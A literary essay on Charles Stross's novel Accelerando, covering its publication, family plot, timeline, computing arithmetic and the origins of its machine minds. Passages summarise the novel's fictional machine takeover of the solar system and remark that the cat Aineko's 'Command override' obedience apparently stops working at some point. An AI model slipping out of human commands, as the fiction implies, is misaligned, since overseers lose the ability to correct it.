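# Accelerando: Charles Stross's novel of the AI singularity as a family saga

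## What is Accelerando, and where did it come from?

*Accelerando* is a science-fiction novel by the British writer Charles Stross. It follows one family, the Macxes, through three generations in which machine minds overtake human ones, dismantle the planets for building material and push what remains of humanity out to Saturn and beyond. The title is the Italian musical direction to speed up. Stross wrote the book as nine stories, which the American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction* printed between 2001 and 2004. Ace Books published them as a single novel in the United States on 5 July 2005. In 2006 it won the Locus Award for best science-fiction novel, and it reached the shortlists for the Hugo, the Arthur C. Clarke Award and the John W. Campbell Memorial Award.

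Critics call a novel made this way a fix-up. The nine stories are grouped into three parts of three. The first part, "Slow Takeoff", takes its title from a term common in writing about machine intelligence. A takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people call it slow or fast depending on how long it lasts.

| Part | Story | Issue of *Asimov's* |
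|---|---|---|
| Slow Takeoff | "Lobsters" | June 2001 |
| Slow Takeoff | "Troubadour" | October/November 2001 |
| Slow Takeoff | "Tourist" | February 2002 |
| Point of Inflection | "Halo" | June 2002 |
| Point of Inflection | "Router" | September 2002 |
| Point of Inflection | "Nightfall" | April 2003 |
| Singularity | "Curator" | December 2003 |
| Singularity | "Elector" | September 2004 |
| Singularity | "Survivor" | October/November 2004 |

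The dates of the last two stories come from the yearly index of Locus, the science fiction trade magazine. In the book's publication history, Stross dates both stories one issue later, putting "Elector" in October/November and "Survivor" in December. The index is probably right, since *Asimov's* posted "Elector" on its website with the September issue.

*Accelerando* was released as a free download before it went on sale. Irving (2005), in *Accelerando! is released to the wild*, told readers of his Toronto blog on 17 June that the download was available. He asked them to get it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to save Stross's bandwidth, and then to buy the printed book. The novel's Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and share it if they credit Stross, make no money from it and do not alter it.

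### The family and the cat

Manfred Macx, the central figure of the first three stories, also gives things away. In "Lobsters", set in the 2010s, he is a "venture altruist" who thinks up workable schemes and hands them to people who will make fortunes from them. In return, the Complete Review's *Accelerando* explains, he never has to pay for anything. Pamela, an accountant, is his fiancée in that story, then his wife, and soon his ex-wife. Kirkus Reviews' *Accelerando* describes her pursuing him around the world with a huge bill for back taxes. Annette Dimarcos, who works for the rocket company Arianespace, begins a relationship with Manfred in "Troubadour" and becomes his second wife. Amber, the daughter of Manfred and Pamela, is in her early teens when she escapes her mother in "Halo", and the middle three stories are mostly about her. Sadeq Khurasani, an imam and engineer, enters the same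 story because Pamela asks him for a ruling against Amber under Islamic law, and he later joins Amber's crew. Sirhan, who becomes prominent in "Curator", is the son of the Amber and Sadeq who stayed at home while software copies of them travelled to another star. The robot cat Aineko belongs first to Manfred and then to Amber. In "Lobsters" it is a "thoroughly upgradeable" Sony product, and its upgrades eventually make it far more than a pet.

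### Singularity, upload, computronium

Stross uses many terms without explaining them, and three are central to the plot. One is the singularity, which the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used to mean the point at which minds smarter than humans drive change so fast that people living before it cannot predict what follows. SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* treats Vinge's concept as the largest influence on Stross's career, beginning with "Lobsters".

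People who use the word "singularity" tend to give only half of its definition. Kirkus Reviews defines it as the arrival of artificial intelligences superior to humankind. A review of an earlier Stross novel in the web magazine Strange Horizons defines it as the point where the future becomes incomprehensible to those who came before. The second definition is rather loose. In 2005 lethargic_man, a blogger from Stross's old Edinburgh writers' group, wrote that by this test alone one could make a good case for the invention of writing around 3100 BCE, or for agriculture several thousand years earlier. One of his readers replied that unpredictability is necessary but not sufficient, and that a true singularity also needs a sustained and increasing rate of change that un-augmented humans cannot keep up with. Another reader asked whether a stick and a clay tablet count as augmentation, and got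 no real answer. The stricter definition fits the novel, where change does not settle down after a generation and people who decline to alter themselves fall steadily further behind.

An upload is a mind copied from a brain and run as software. The idea owes much to the Austrian-born roboticist Hans Moravec, whose name comes up repeatedly in the novel. He imagined a simulation taking over the brain's work a little at a time. Stross's first uploads, in "Lobsters", are California spiny lobsters, copied "one neuron at a time", who telephone Manfred because they want to get away from humans. By "Router", Amber and 62 others have had themselves copied to crew a starship about the size of a drinks can.

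The ship is made of computronium, which the reviewer at Fourmilab defines as matter engineered at the molecular scale to perform the most computation that its mass and the free energy around it allow. Kirkus Reviews uses the word for microscopic artificial intelligences, but it ordinarily means the material that minds run on, not the minds themselves. The distinction matters for the story because the machine minds want the planets for their mass. Over the course of the book, a substantial fraction of the solar system changes from what Stross calls "dumb matter" into computronium.

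The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had already put dates to much of this in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a forecast with separate chapters on 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Two reviewers who agree about little else both think Stross's novel draws on that book. Fourmilab's review describes the scenario as essentially Kurzweil's, with additions to make it more interesting. The Stone City's *Accelerando* (2005), a hostile review on a personal blog, limits the claim to the first few stories, which it says draw heavily on the matching chapters in Kurzweil. At the opening of "Troubadour", set three years after "Lobsters", Manfred is planning "a concert for the spiritual machines", which looks like a small allusion to Kurzweil's title.

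### A programmer on the edge of a breakdown

Stross qualified as a pharmacist in 1987, retrained in computer science and worked as a technical author and programmer until 2000. In the late 1990s he worked at Datacash, a start-up that handled card payments for online shops. Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* quotes his account of spending most of two years under stress and writing fiction as a "therapeutic distraction". Much of the trouble in late 1998 and early 1999 came from a French bank's payment system. After processing a transaction, it would lose the acknowledgement if the line between London and Paris failed at that moment, and it might refund a customer at a different exchange rate from the one used for the charge.

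That passage mentions a couple of short stories and weekend work on a comic horror novel, but not "Lobsters", so the link between the job and this particular book rests on what Stross has said elsewhere. He made the connection on his blog in June 2005, just before publication, and again in an AFP interview twenty years after the novel came out. He told the agency he had been trying to "bottle up all the future shock I was living with" while "on the edge of a nervous breakdown" from coping with an exponential growth curve. That seems a fair description of how the early stories read, since Manfred works like a start-up programmer, though with more equipment.

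The ideas came largely from Extropians, a mailing list from before social media where enthusiasts discussed self-improving AI, the singularity, space colonisation and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Stross, who belonged to the list, described its members to AFP as "some interesting and very odd people" with a strong libertarian bent. Finney (2002) wrote in *Lobsters by Charles Stross*, a message to the list, that the story in places "reads like an Extropian chat room come to life", though he found the style a little modern for his taste and the sex scene at the end uncomfortable. Hibbert (2006), in *Accelerando*, a review for the Libertarian Futurist Society, remarked that Stross had been hanging around the Extropian lists "and it shows", citing the characters who split themselves into several copies and later merge the memories.

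It is less clear how much of the politics Stross adopted along with the ideas. In *Charles Stross* (2005), a Locus interview from that January, he called himself a dyed-in-the-wool Liberal in the British sense and said that the one thing he opposed politically was excessive ideological dogmatism. His hero, Manfred, is not much of a libertarian either, since one of his projects in "Troubadour" is a workable system of central planning for the state. The list seems to have given Stross technologies and a vocabulary to use as he liked, and he has since become openly sceptical of the beliefs that went with them.

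### When he wrote it

Stross says he wrote "Lobsters" in 1998. Posting as cstross on the forum Hacker News, he corrected someone who thought the text dated from 2005, and added that the direction of things was obvious by the late 1990s. lethargic_man similarly says that most of the story's contents already existed, at least in embryonic form, when he first read it in 1999, but he gives 1999 as the year it was written.

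Some of the other dates in Stross's comment are off by a year. He remembered the story appearing in *Asimov's* in 2002 and making the Hugo and Nebula shortlists in 2003. Locus records it in the June 2001 issue, and Finney was already passing on news of the Hugo nomination in May 2002. Only the Nebula nomination was in 2003, according to Fantastic Fiction's *Lobsters*. Stross may also be off by a year on dates that can't be checked, so the evidence supports little more precision than "1998 or 1999".

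The difference in dates affects how much Stross could owe to Kurzweil. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out at the very start of 1999, so if Stross's date is right, the book cannot have shaped "Lobsters", though it may have influenced the later stories. Stross told AFP that he believes Kurzweil "strip-mined" the conversations on the Extropians list for his own books. Nothing in the interview supports this, but if both men drew on the same discussions, their futures could be alike without either having copied the other.

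Stross had not planned a novel. He thought "Lobsters" needed a sequel, and halfway through writing it, he told Locus, he had the "insane idea" of a trilogy of trilogies covering three generations. The project took five years, which he calls a personal record in his acknowledgements. He also thanks Gardner Dozois, then the editor of *Asimov's*, and Dozois's colleague Sheila Williams there. "Lobsters", "Halo" and "Nightfall" each received a Hugo nomination, and "Router" was shortlisted for a British Science Fiction Association award. For the book, Stross fixed a couple of major plot inconsistencies that had crept in over the years and cut information that the separate stories had needed to repeat. He estimated that the book differs from the magazine versions by about 10%.

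### What critics made of it

SF Encyclopedia, the field's standard reference work, calls *Accelerando* the "fullest attempt yet" by a science-fiction writer to show what a singularity would do to human life, and one of the most memorable works of its decade. It credits the novel's dense storytelling and Stross's willingness to work out the consequences of small hints in the early stories.

Fourmilab's reviewer, writing in 2011, enjoyed the book for similar reasons. He especially liked that Stross imagines the unintended results of a singularity as well as the intended ones. He points out that many people predicted electronic mail but hardly anyone predicted spam. He calls the novel a pure delight for readers who already know the ideas and advises everyone else to keep a search box open.

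The Stone City's reviewer thinks the novel's density hides a lack of depth. He finds the prose shallow and the characters allegorical, with Pamela standing for social and biological conservatism and Manfred for human innovation, and he complains that Stross touches on important concepts without exploring them or even seeming to notice them. The review can seem ill-tempered (it compares reading the book to taking a Labrador round an art museum), but *Publishers Weekly*, which was otherwise impressed, also complained of "flat characters" and of ideas that go off like fireworks, so that the connections between them are lost. The Complete Review is milder. It says the book holds together as a novel and has main characters strong enough to carry it, but still feels like stories strung together.

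## How does the novel fit the singularity into the life of one family?

The nine stories in *Accelerando* run from a summer in the early 2010s to a time so far ahead that the narrator is no longer sure which century it is. The gaps between stories are roughly a decade in the middle of the book, but not at either end. Readers tend to remember the spacing as regular. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on the forum LessWrong, for example, describes a decade passing between each chapter and the next.

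"Troubadour" opens "Three years later", after the events of "Lobsters". In "Tourist", a character recalls that Manfred had a similar panic attack "in Amsterdam eight years ago", which puts "Tourist" five years after "Troubadour". The narrator sets "Tourist" on the eve of the century's third decade, so "Lobsters" takes place in about 2012. This agrees with Manfred's remark in "Lobsters" that the KGB, which ceased to exist in 1991, has been gone for more than twenty years. "Halo" is set in the fourth decade and "Router" in the fifth. "Elector" takes place half a Saturnian year, or nearly fifteen Earth years, after "Curator", and "Survivor" takes place centuries after that.

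| Part | Chapter | When | Leading Macx | Main event | State of the solar system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Takeoff | 1. "Lobsters" | About 2012 | Manfred | He finds the uploaded lobsters work in space; Pamela forces him into marriage | Untouched; births still add more thinking power than factories |
| Slow Takeoff | 2. "Troubadour" | About 2015 | Manfred | He wriggles out of a divorce settlement; Amber is born | Factories draw level with births |
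| Slow Takeoff | 3. "Tourist" | About 2020 | Manfred | A thief takes the glasses that hold his memories | Machines do most of the thinking; lobsters mine an asteroid |
| Point of Inflection | 4. "Halo" | 2030s | Amber | She escapes to Jupiter and founds her own state | Computing power doubles every 231 days |
| Point of Inflection | 5. "Router" | 2040s | Amber's software copy | Her starship reaches an alien communications device | Mercury gone, Venus next, shells of computers around the Sun |
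| Point of Inflection | 6. "Nightfall" | Later in the voyage | Amber's software copy | The crew is trapped in an alien network and gets out | Offstage |
| Singularity | 7. "Curator" | Second half of the century | Sirhan | The crew comes home bankrupt | Humans live in floating habitats at Saturn |
| Singularity | 8. "Elector" | Nearly 15 years later | Amber | She loses an election over whether to flee | Posthuman minds hold the inner planets |
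| Singularity | 9. "Survivor" | Centuries later | Manfred, in more than one copy | Aineko returns with an offer for him | Left behind; the family lives near another star |

Amber's age does not quite fit the decades. She is newborn in "Troubadour", so she must be about five in "Tourist", but she is still in her early teens in "Halo", which puts only seven to nine years between the last two stories. A few inconsistencies of this size remained after Stross revised the stories for the book.

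### Babies and bulletins

The novel has two layers of narration. In one, members of the Macx family marry, divorce, fight over custody, run away and refuse to speak to one another. In the other, which interrupts the family's story every so often after a row of asterisks, the narrator reports in the present tense on the state of the world. These reports usually begin with "Welcome to", as in "Welcome to the early twenty-first century, human" from "Troubadour". The word "human" makes more sense if the narrator is the robot cat Aineko, as Stross considers it to be.

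The bulletins mix statistics with jokes. At the start of the third decade there are ten microprocessors for every human being, and the number doubles every fourteen months. Progress has recently made the high-street clothes shop, the flushing toilet, the main battle tank and the first generation of quantum computers obsolete, but fusion power is still fifty years away.

The LessWrong post separates this layer from the rest of the book. Its compiler collected the bulletins, removed as much of the family plot as possible, and judged that the result works reasonably well on its own. Separating the family plot from the bulletins would be harder, at least in the early chapters, because the family's quarrels are about the same subject as the bulletins.

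Manfred and Pamela argue over breakfast in "Lobsters" about whether to have children. He thinks the world is changing too fast for even a twenty-year commitment, and asks whether she would feel happy about the future if it were 1901 and she had just married a buggy-whip mogul. Pamela thinks the singularity is an illusion, like the Y2K bug. She expects a huge generation of pensioners with too few taxpayers to support them, and she wants Manfred to come home, pay his taxes and raise a family.

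Pamela settles the argument by force. She ties Manfred up in his hotel room, has sex with him to conceive a child he has said he does not want, and tells him to sign the marriage licence in the morning. She says she wanted to take what was hers before the singularity took him, and promises that in a few months she will give him "a new intelligence" to look after. The narrator also thinks of babies as new intelligence. The bulletin in "Lobsters" compares the day's fifty thousand births with the day's output of computer motherboards, as two sources of new thinking power. Amber is born in "Troubadour", where the bulletin repeats the comparison with 45,000 births, so she is in effect counted as part of the day's new thinking power.

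The divorce in "Troubadour" shows acceleration affecting something familiar. Pamela's lawyer has automated his lawsuits, and one reaches Manfred's companies every sixteen seconds. Manfred calculates that another week of this would fill every court in the United States. But he has automated the companies too, and within about a week their number grows from more than sixteen thousand when the suits begin to 1,048,575 at the final confrontation, which a programmer would recognise as one less than two to the twentieth power. That is six doublings, so even a reader who skips the bulletins sees exponential growth in the couple's divorce.

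Custody works similarly in "Halo". Amber escapes her mother by selling herself into slavery to a shell company in Yemen, under a scheme that Manfred and Annette devised, and then signs on for a mining voyage to Jupiter. Each rupture in the family is also a migration. Manfred's life moves into the network, Amber leaves Earth, and a copy of her leaves the solar system.

### Do the numbers add up?

The narrator usually measures thinking in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and Stross supplies enough figures for a reader to check his sums.

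The arithmetic in "Lobsters" works. Factories in Indonesia and Mexico produce a quarter of a million motherboards a day, with processors rated at a little over ten petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). The narrator puts each processor at about a tenth of the lowest plausible figure for a human brain, so a day's boards equal about 25,000 brains, compared with 50,000 babies born the same day. One more doubling would make the two numbers equal, and the narrator expects silicon to overtake in fourteen months, which matches the doubling time in "Tourist".

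The figures in "Troubadour" are less consistent. Three years have passed, yet the moment when new machines add more processing power than newborn babies is still ten months off. The story equates 45,000 babies with 10^23 MIPS (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), or about 2 × 10^18 MIPS per brain. That is some twenty million times the lower bound in "Lobsters" and far above the estimates in print when Stross was writing. Moravec's estimate from the late 1990s, about 100 million (10^8) MIPS, is twenty billion times lower. Kurzweil's in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 20 million billion calculations a second, equals 2 × 10^10 MIPS and is a hundred million times lower.

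A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that Stross calculated in single instructions per second but wrote "MIPS". In that case, the estimate for a brain in "Troubadour" falls to about twenty times the lower bound in "Lobsters", and each of the thirty million microprocessors made that day would run at about three petaflops, in the same range as the earlier boards. The number of births is also wrong, since there were about 380,000 a day worldwide in the 2010s, but correcting it would change the figure per brain by less than a factor of ten.

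Anyone checking these sums may run into lost superscripts. Free copies of the novel often print 10^23 as "1023" and 10^33 as "1033", and the LessWrong discussion has "1042" for 10^42. Taken literally, the flattened figures would give all the babies in the world a combined computing power about equal to that of one desktop machine from around 2000.

The longer projection is more consistent than its starting point. The narrator of "Troubadour" gives the planets a combined mass of 2 × 10^27 kilograms (the true figure is nearer 2.7 × 10^27) and sets a critical threshold of one MIPS per gram, or 2 × 10^30 MIPS in total. The solar system should reach this threshold around 2026, about ten years after machines overtake births as the main source of new processing power. The singularity lies beyond it. The narrator ends the same bulletin by saying that the time left is "down to single-digit years",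 which is hard to reconcile with a wait of nearly eleven.

By the fourth decade, in "Halo", the total is 10^33 MIPS, 500 times the threshold, and doubles every 20 million seconds, or 231 days. At that rate, growing from the threshold to this total takes nine doublings, or a little under six years, which counting from 2026 gives about 2032. So the forecast in one story and the report in another, which *Asimov's* printed eight months apart, agree to within a year or two.

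The last of the three bulletins in "Router" puts total computing power at 10^42 MIPS, a billion times the 10^33 in "Halo". That is about thirty doublings, which would take nineteen years at 231 days each. But growth has not been steady. In the chapter's first bulletin, the narrator reports that computing has levelled off at about a thousand MIPS per gram, because nearly all the matter in the solar system is still locked inside planets. That makes a total of 2 × 10^33 MIPS, only one doubling more than in "Halo". The other twenty-nine doublings must come after the dismantling of the planets gets going. If they all fit into the 2040s, the doubling time must have fallen to about four months.

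In the novel's bulletins, growth in computing stalls for lack of material, then jumps when a new supply opens up. Fourmilab's plot summary leaves out this pause and describes continued exponential growth.

Stross seems to have kept track of the totals. The narrator says 10^42 MIPS is enough for a billion civilisations as complex as the one just before the dismantling. Dividing by a billion gives 10^33, the figure from "Halo".

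### Two Ambers

For the first four chapters, a reader can measure time by generations, as in any family saga, though even there only roughly. Amber begins as an embryo in liquid nitrogen, and Pamela has her brought to term during the divorce. Manfred learns from his wife's lawyer that he has a daughter and can watch her on the clinic's webcam.

In "Router", a copy of Amber travels on the starship *Field Circus* while the original stays behind. A laser near Jupiter pushes the ship towards a brown dwarf, a body too small to burn as the Sun does, about three light years away. During the flight, the solar system goes through what the narrator calls "the moment of maximum change". The original Amber, now older, lives through it in the space around Jupiter. The narrator adds that nobody can tell whether she ever thinks of her "relativistic twin".

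Sirhan's parents, the Amber and Sadeq who stayed, both die before the ship gets back. So in "Curator" the returning Amber meets a grown man who is her son by descent, though she never carried him, raised him or knew about him. Their conflict follows the old plot of the neglectful parent and the resentful child, but Sirhan's lifetime of grievances against his mother concerns things this Amber did not do.

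Long life adds to the confusion. Pamela, Manfred and Annette are all still around in "Curator", in various forms, so grandparents, parent and grandson appear in the same story as adults with their own plans. A saga normally relies on death to make room for the next generation. In "Survivor", Sirhan and his partner Rita are bringing up a boy called Manni, a clone of Sirhan's grandfather Manfred.

The later chapters count time in gigaseconds. A gigasecond is a billion seconds, or about 31.7 years, which is close to a human generation but isn't based on births or the Earth's orbit. The unit first appears in "Tourist" as a joke, when Manfred rattles off the slogans of a group that shares one mind among several bodies. One slogan adapts the 1960s advice about not trusting people over thirty for people who can copy themselves, warning against anyone whose mind "hasn't forked for more than a gigasecond".

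Even a gigasecond is a poor measure of time for minds that run at different speeds. The narrator says that before the *Field Circus* returns to Jupiter, the fast thinkers at home will experience as much time as the universe has left until stars stop forming, which is many billions of years. For anyone living inside the computers around the Sun, the time between "Router" and "Curator" is therefore longer than the history of life on Earth, and the scheme of three generations describes only the people whose minds stay slow.

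A character who spent those decades at the centre of events would probably become impossible for readers to follow. The voyage avoids this because Amber's copy, in effect, sleeps through the changes and comes home knowing as little as the reader does. Sirhan and others then have to explain to her what has happened. Travellers in older fiction slept for a century or took a time machine for much the same reason. Here the device also follows from the rest of the plot, because a society that can copy minds can easily send them to another star.

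### People who fall behind

The family gives the reader a fixed scale for measuring change. A billionfold rise in computing power is too large a number to mean much when a bulletin reports it, but it is easy to grasp when it leaves a particular person stranded.

The best example is in "Tourist", where a boy called Jack mugs Manfred in Edinburgh and runs off with his glasses and belt pouch. These hold much of Manfred's exocortex, the software and outside processors that do part of his thinking. Without them he cannot remember why he came to Scotland or look at an idea from several sides at once, and he wonders whether this is what consciousness used to be like. He has lost everything that set him apart from an ordinary person of our own time, and Stross describes that ordinary state of mind as though it were a head injury.

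Jack, meanwhile, puts the glasses on and tries to close business deals in Manfred's name, in a broad Scots accent. The few lines about his mother convey the harm done by the transition more concisely than any of the bulletins. She worked in a call centre until people stopped needing humans on the other end of the phone. Now she stacks shelves for companies that appear and vanish within weeks, and that work is becoming scarce too.

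Each of the older Macxes eventually gets left behind. Manfred is ahead of everyone in "Lobsters" but close to collapse by "Tourist". Amber rules her own small state near Jupiter as a young woman, then returns from an interstellar voyage and finds that she cannot afford to exist. Because whoever is at the centre of a story is sooner or later out of date, the reader always has a character who shares their confusion.

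Focusing on one family limits the novel's pace. The review *Stross, Charles -- Accelerando* observes that, despite the title, the narrative's rate of change stays fairly constant because the story keeps to human protagonists even after humanity has become an afterthought in the solar system. That seems right, since a chapter of "Elector", with its election campaign and family conferences, moves no faster than a chapter of "Troubadour". The acceleration is all in the bulletins and in the gaps between stories.

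The slow build-up does at least suit the kind of transition Stross had in mind. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge listed the novel under "soft takeoff", in which the passage through the singularity takes years, rather than "hard takeoff", in which it is over in a very short time. A hard takeoff could hardly fill a family saga because no one would have time to grow up.

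### What happens offstage

Sending Amber to another star has a drawback, because the solar system has its busiest years while she is away. When the narrator announces the moment of maximum change, Mercury is already gone, Venus is next, and eight in ten people have joined the new order. The novel sets no scene in the solar system at this point, but describes it in a few paragraphs before returning to the ship.

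The novel reports the moment of maximum change in a bulletin in "Router", where it would be easy to miss. The compiler of the LessWrong post missed it at first, despite having gone back to the novel specifically to find its account of the transition. In the discussion below the post, which Stross joined, the compiler admitted to having forgotten two of the "Router" bulletins, including this one, although they were among the most important moments the post was meant to collect.

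The narrator's defence is that nobody outside the accelerated civilisation can really know what is happening inside, because the computation there far exceeds anything an observer could receive. This fits the idea of a singularity as the point past which prediction fails, and a writer who takes that idea seriously can hardly set a scene on the far side. But the narrator does not keep to this defence, and reports in the same passage that death has been abolished inside, that a thousand ideologies are flowering and that a million human civilisations are thriving in corners of the great mind.

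The defence also applies only to what follows the change, and humans witnessed the approach to it. Those who remain on Earth huddle in walled enclaves, watch towers of drifting machinery scour the coasts and mistake acceleration for collapse. Stross could have told a story through any of them, or through the Amber who stayed at Jupiter, a Macx who was there as the change happened. He instead followed the other Amber, who missed it.

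Sorting the steps of the transition by how the novel presents them gives a rather lopsided list.

| Step | Treatment in the novel |
|---|---|
| The first uploads, of lobsters, ask for asylum | Shown in "Lobsters" |
| Companies run themselves without staff | Shown in "Troubadour" |
| People keep much of their minds outside their heads | Shown in "Tourist" |
| A dead man's partial copy runs on living people's brains | Shown in "Tourist" |
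| Machines come to do most of the thinking on Earth | Announced in "Tourist" |
| Computing passes one MIPS per gram | Falls between "Tourist" and "Halo" |
| Scientists first upload a complete human mind | Falls between "Tourist" and "Router" |
| Machines take Mercury apart | Announced in "Router" |
| Most of humanity joins the new civilisation | Announced in "Router" |
| Humans find they cannot compete with the new minds | Shown in "Curator" and "Elector" |
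| Someone decides to dismantle an inhabited solar system | Missing |
| The new minds stop sharing human interests | Missing |
| Anyone tries to control the new minds | Missing |

The novel shows nearly all of the early, small steps and the late consequences, but readers learn about the events in between mostly secondhand. By the definition in "Troubadour", the singularity should follow the crossing of one MIPS per gram, which happens between two chapters, some time around 2026. The title of the third part places it decades later. The crew of the *Field Circus* cannot agree on when it happened either, and one of them dates it to 1969, when two computers first exchanged data over the network that became the internet. Stross may well have meant this to make fun of anyone who expects the singularity to arrive on a particular day.

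The absence of any attempt to control AI is harder to explain as a deliberate choice. People in the first three chapters argue constantly about artificial minds, but nearly always about what humans owe them. Manfred will not let a space entrepreneur use the lobsters without an employment contract, because he thinks the way people treat lobsters now will decide how they treat human uploads later. His Italian friend Gianni is running for a European post called Representative for Intelligence Oversight. He wants the job, which sounds like a regulator's, so that he can get thinking software the right to vote and own property.

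The novel comes closest to discussing containment in a scene about kittens that a laboratory has uploaded to guide bombs. Manfred expects that nobody will be allowed to run them freely, since they would grow into clever, solitary killers. He agrees that they would be too dangerous to have around, but it bothers him that they are prisoners under a permanent death sentence and have done nothing to deserve it. Nobody in the scene asks what people should do about a dangerous mind that is more intelligent than a cat.

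By the 2040s the world has a working defence against self-copying nanomachines. The bulletin on maximum change mentions a planetary immune system, built out of the old World Health Organization, which contains a million outbreaks of them. The narrator mentions no equivalent defence against machines that think.

One artificial mind in the early chapters, the cat Aineko, does have a working control. When Manfred disappears in "Tourist", Annette asks Aineko where he went, and the cat tells her to go away. She says "Command override" and orders it to hand over its records. Aineko calls her a bitch but obeys. Orders like that must have stopped working at some point in the following decades, but the novel never shows when.

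## How does machine intelligence arise in the novel, and has AI followed that route?

The machine minds that take over the solar system in *Accelerando* have several origins. Some start as copies of animals and, later, of people. Others start as software that does part of its owner's thinking, or as companies that no longer need staff. They appear one after another over roughly thirty years, and for most of that time none of them is in charge.

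### The lobsters

The novel's first machine intelligence telephones Manfred in "Lobsters". It has a thick Russian accent, claims to belong to the KGB and wants to defect. Manfred takes it for an obsolete spying program and throws the phone into a canal. It reaches him again the next day and explains that it is, or used to be, a group of California spiny lobsters.

Stross covers the copying procedure in a few lines of dialogue. Researchers take one neuron, map its connections and replace it with microelectrodes that deliver the same outputs from a simulation. They repeat this for each remaining neuron until the simulator holds a working copy of the whole brain. They began in San Diego with the stomatogastric ganglion, the cluster of nerve cells that controls a lobster's stomach. The laboratory belongs to Jim Bezier, a rich man with an untreatable brain tumour. Manfred thinks the tumour explains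 Bezier's interest in uploading.

The copies needed more than a lobster's brain to make the phone call. They had absorbed an expert system (a program that draws conclusions from stored knowledge) and hacked the website of the Moscow Windows NT User Group. They learned English by setting up a neural network with a billion nodes and feeding it *Teletubbies* and *Sesame Street*. Even so, the narrator describes them as a dim-witted huddle of crustaceans who are unclear on the idea of dry land, unlike the sleek superhuman intelligences that people used to expect.

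Manfred finds the lobsters a job with Bob Franklin, an investor who wants to build a self-replicating factory on a comet. Once the comet is more than a couple of light-minutes away, the signal delay will make the factory impossible to control from Earth. A human crew would cost too much, and Franklin doubts that anyone can write a good enough AI that decade. The lobsters get the job because people in this future can copy a brain before they know how to design one.

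By "Tourist", the novel's first uploads have emigrated and are mining in space, and already feel obsolete. The cat Aineko, listening in from Edinburgh, hears them singing about intelligence too slow for the pace of change. They have fallen behind rather than improving themselves and taking over.

### Employees or property?

Franklin first thinks of buying the lobsters from Bezier as intellectual property. Manfred refuses to help on those terms, and their argument in the bar begins the novel's legal plot.

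Pamela objects that deleting software is not killing, since someone can restart the same mind on another machine. Franklin doubts that the lobsters are conscious. He sees them as a network of ten million neurons connected to some grammar software and a poor store of knowledge. Manfred does not answer either objection directly, but tells Franklin that people will say the same about Franklin when his body fails and he wants to live on as an upload.

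Manfred worries that the treatment of the lobsters will set a precedent for human uploads, which he expects within a couple of years. He doesn't claim that a lobster deserves the same treatment as a human. He knows of six other companies working on uploading, and none of them has considered the legal status of uploads.

The argument avoids the question of whether lobsters are conscious, but it assumes that courts will find it hard to distinguish lobsters from humans. Courts make that distinction now, and boiling lobsters alive has not done much damage to human rights. A legislature could presumably protect uploaded humans while leaving uploaded lobsters as property.

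Franklin has a more practical reason to give in, because that morning Manfred patented the use of lobster-derived autopilots in spacecraft and assigned the rights to a foundation. Franklin must now either give the lobsters an employment contract or do without them. *HADRON AGE SF (42)* (Glenn, 2022), part of a series on the period's best science-fiction adventures, describes Manfred as helping to establish a legal precedent for the rights of future AIs and uploads. This is a precedent only in a loose sense, because a private contract does not bind courts.

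The question is still open eight years later in "Tourist", where the politician Gianni worries that copyright law, not civil rights law, will govern uploads. He wants an Equal Rights Amendment that covers all sapient beings, including thinking software. To pass it, he needs the support of a wealthy group mind in Edinburgh, so he sends Manfred to negotiate.

### When Manfred loses his glasses

By this time much of Manfred is software. In "Lobsters" his glasses already connect his brain to a thousand petaflops of computing power. The narrator's lower bound for a human brain in the same chapter works out at about a hundred petaflops, so by that measure Manfred has ten brains' worth of processing outside his head.

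This outside part is his exocortex, which the narrator usually calls his metacortex. It consists of software agents that borrow processing time from any convenient machine, including the cat. When he finds a dead kitten outside his hotel room, he sends agents to look up arrest statistics and Dutch animal-cruelty law. In "Troubadour" the agents research whatever he has come across and report their findings at night. To help Manfred through his divorce, the exocortex also uses electrodes in his brain to fill his dreams of Pamela with revulsion and shame so that he will stop wanting her, but after several weeks he still does.

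When Jack steals Manfred's glasses and belt pouch in "Tourist", the software agents keep running. They address Jack as their new focus and show him Manfred's view of the world. He takes one of Manfred's deals to a church that worships the physicist Frank Tipler and tells the minister that he knows about its plutonium speculation. The sales pitch fails because Manfred gives everything away, so Jack ends up offering uploaded lobsters to run a uranium reprocessing plant, apparently for free. About thirty seconds later he is picking himself up off the church steps. Meanwhile, a stray query about accessories for Russian army boots, which must be Jack's, surfaces in Manfred's own head.

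Manfred has backups. Members of the group mind lend him a spare pair of glasses, and he downloads the parts of himself that need no protection, mainly public opinions and rants, over a slow wireless link. His personal memories stay locked until he can prove who he is. He feels as if he has lost fifty IQ points and cannot send agents to test his ideas. Annette buys the stolen equipment back from Jack for two hundred euros, and Manfred recovers soon after putting his own glasses back on.

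The episode is partly a comedy about identity theft, but it also lays the groundwork for later chapters. If the software can act as Manfred on someone else's head, however badly, then his mind has already begun to move out of his body. This happened as he kept adding useful tools, without anyone deciding to upload him.

### The Franklin Collective

The group mind he has come to see is a similar half-measure. Bob Franklin died of a brain tumour not long after hiring the lobsters, when nobody could yet copy a whole human brain. Expensive monitoring equipment had captured a couple of petabytes of recordings, which the characters call partials. He left these and his money to his followers, who can use his research funds only if they regularly run him in their own heads.

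The members do this through brain implants. A woman called Monica sometimes speaks as herself, sometimes as Franklin and sometimes as both, and Franklin can occupy two bodies in the same room. Because the recordings are incomplete, the members fill the gaps with parts of their own personalities. Monica says anyone is free to leave, but Annette points out that nobody does.

The Collective opposes Gianni's amendment for reasons he had not expected. One member, Alan, thinks one person, one vote is obsolete. A law that counts individuals has to specify whether a mind spread over several bodies gets one vote or several, and in his view the amendment does not address this. Monica compares the amendment to a nineteenth-century proposal to give the vote only to the wives of landowners. Annette sees elitism in their objections, and she has a point, since a rich group that can recruit more bodies would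 gain from a system that counted them.

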